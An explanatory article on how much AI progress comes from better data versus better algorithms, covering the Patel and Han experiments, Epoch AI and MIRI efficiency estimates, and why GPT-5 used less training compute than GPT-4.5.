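Some gains credited to better methods may come from better data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge objects that forecasters call whatever progress remains after they account for computation "algorithmic progress". Better text can give a model a better prior without improving its approximation method.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of better data and better recipes separately. They trained small models using different combinations of seven published recipes for building and training a transformer and seven public collections of text, covering 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better recipes a gain of 3.7 on a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

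Patel and Han describe the gains from recipes and data as mostly independent, since the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect accounts for 88% of the variation in the scores. But the combined compute-equivalent gain was again smaller than the product of the separate gains. That product is 44, while the measured joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year amounts to only about 15 over six years.

The small gain from recipes agrees with the tests on single components, because all the recipes used transformers and so the comparison left out the switch from LSTMs. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the models was unimportant. In their view, much of it made larger training runs possible by preventing failures that appear only in big models, which a comparison at 10¹⁹ operations can't detect. They also suspect that selecting data carefully matters less for large models, which have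 room to learn from poor text as well as good text.

### How fast do methods improve?

More recent estimates of the yearly gain are higher than the 2024 figure of about threefold, and very uncertain. To compare models that never took the same tests, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

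where C now stands for a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through others that overlap with both.

In one paper, Epoch AI's main method implies that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from twofold to 50-fold. Two other methods in the paper gave yearly reductions of tenfold and 20-fold.

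MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from an organisation that studies risks from AI, measures how quickly later developers catch up with earlier models. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training computation than any before them. The median line for 2023 to 2025 shows the required computation falling 16-fold a year. A weighted average gives about 60-fold, which means the required computation halves every two months. The article's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

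Each line is based on only a few models, which can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. If that fivefold gain in efficiency repeated every month, the yearly gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

Catching up is also easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3% of the computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT itself. Rates of catching up therefore partly reflect how well developers reuse other developers' computation, so a 60-fold gain can't all be credited to better methods.

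Estimates that agree may still measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* looks at three estimates that put the halving time at six to eight months. Two are for the computation needed to train a model, and the third is for the computation needed to run one.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a better model than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably used less computation in training. Ho and colleagues give GPT-5 a capability score of 2.65 at its high reasoning setting, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. That difference equals about a year of progress, since the best available models had been improving by about 0.55 a year. Earlier GPT models had each used about a hundred times more computation than the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's news article *Where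 have the really big AI models gone?*

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes the drop to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text, which often includes reinforcement learning. The comparison between the two models is good evidence that the size of the final training run doesn't determine how capable a model is.

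A developer's decision to abandon a larger training run is weak evidence that extra computation had stopped helping, because the larger run may have worked but been a worse use of the money than something else. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much GPT-4.5 should gain from ten times GPT-4's initial training computation. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted.

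GPT-5 also needed computation outside its final training run. At its high setting, it uses test-time computation to reason before it answers. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely took more computation than GPT-4.5 when experiments during development are included. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development was about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025.

### What history cannot separate

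The historical record contains old methods used with little computation and new methods used with a lot, but hardly any old methods used with a lot. It can't show how well GPT-4 would have done with ten times the computation and the techniques of its day, because OpenAI never trained that model. Statistical analyses therefore have to rely on an assumption. The 2024 estimate assumed that every developer's methods were equally good at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false and could badly distort the result, since developers with more computation may also have better methods. Epoch AI reports that the true rate of improvement might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

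Experiments such as those by Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by varying the method and the amount of computation separately, but so far they have used only small models.

Neither approach shows what caused the new methods. If researchers needed large computers to discover them, some of the gain from methods comes indirectly from computation, as Moravec predicted. Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." An idea can also fail a small test and succeed in a large one, and a researcher with only a small computer would probably discard it.
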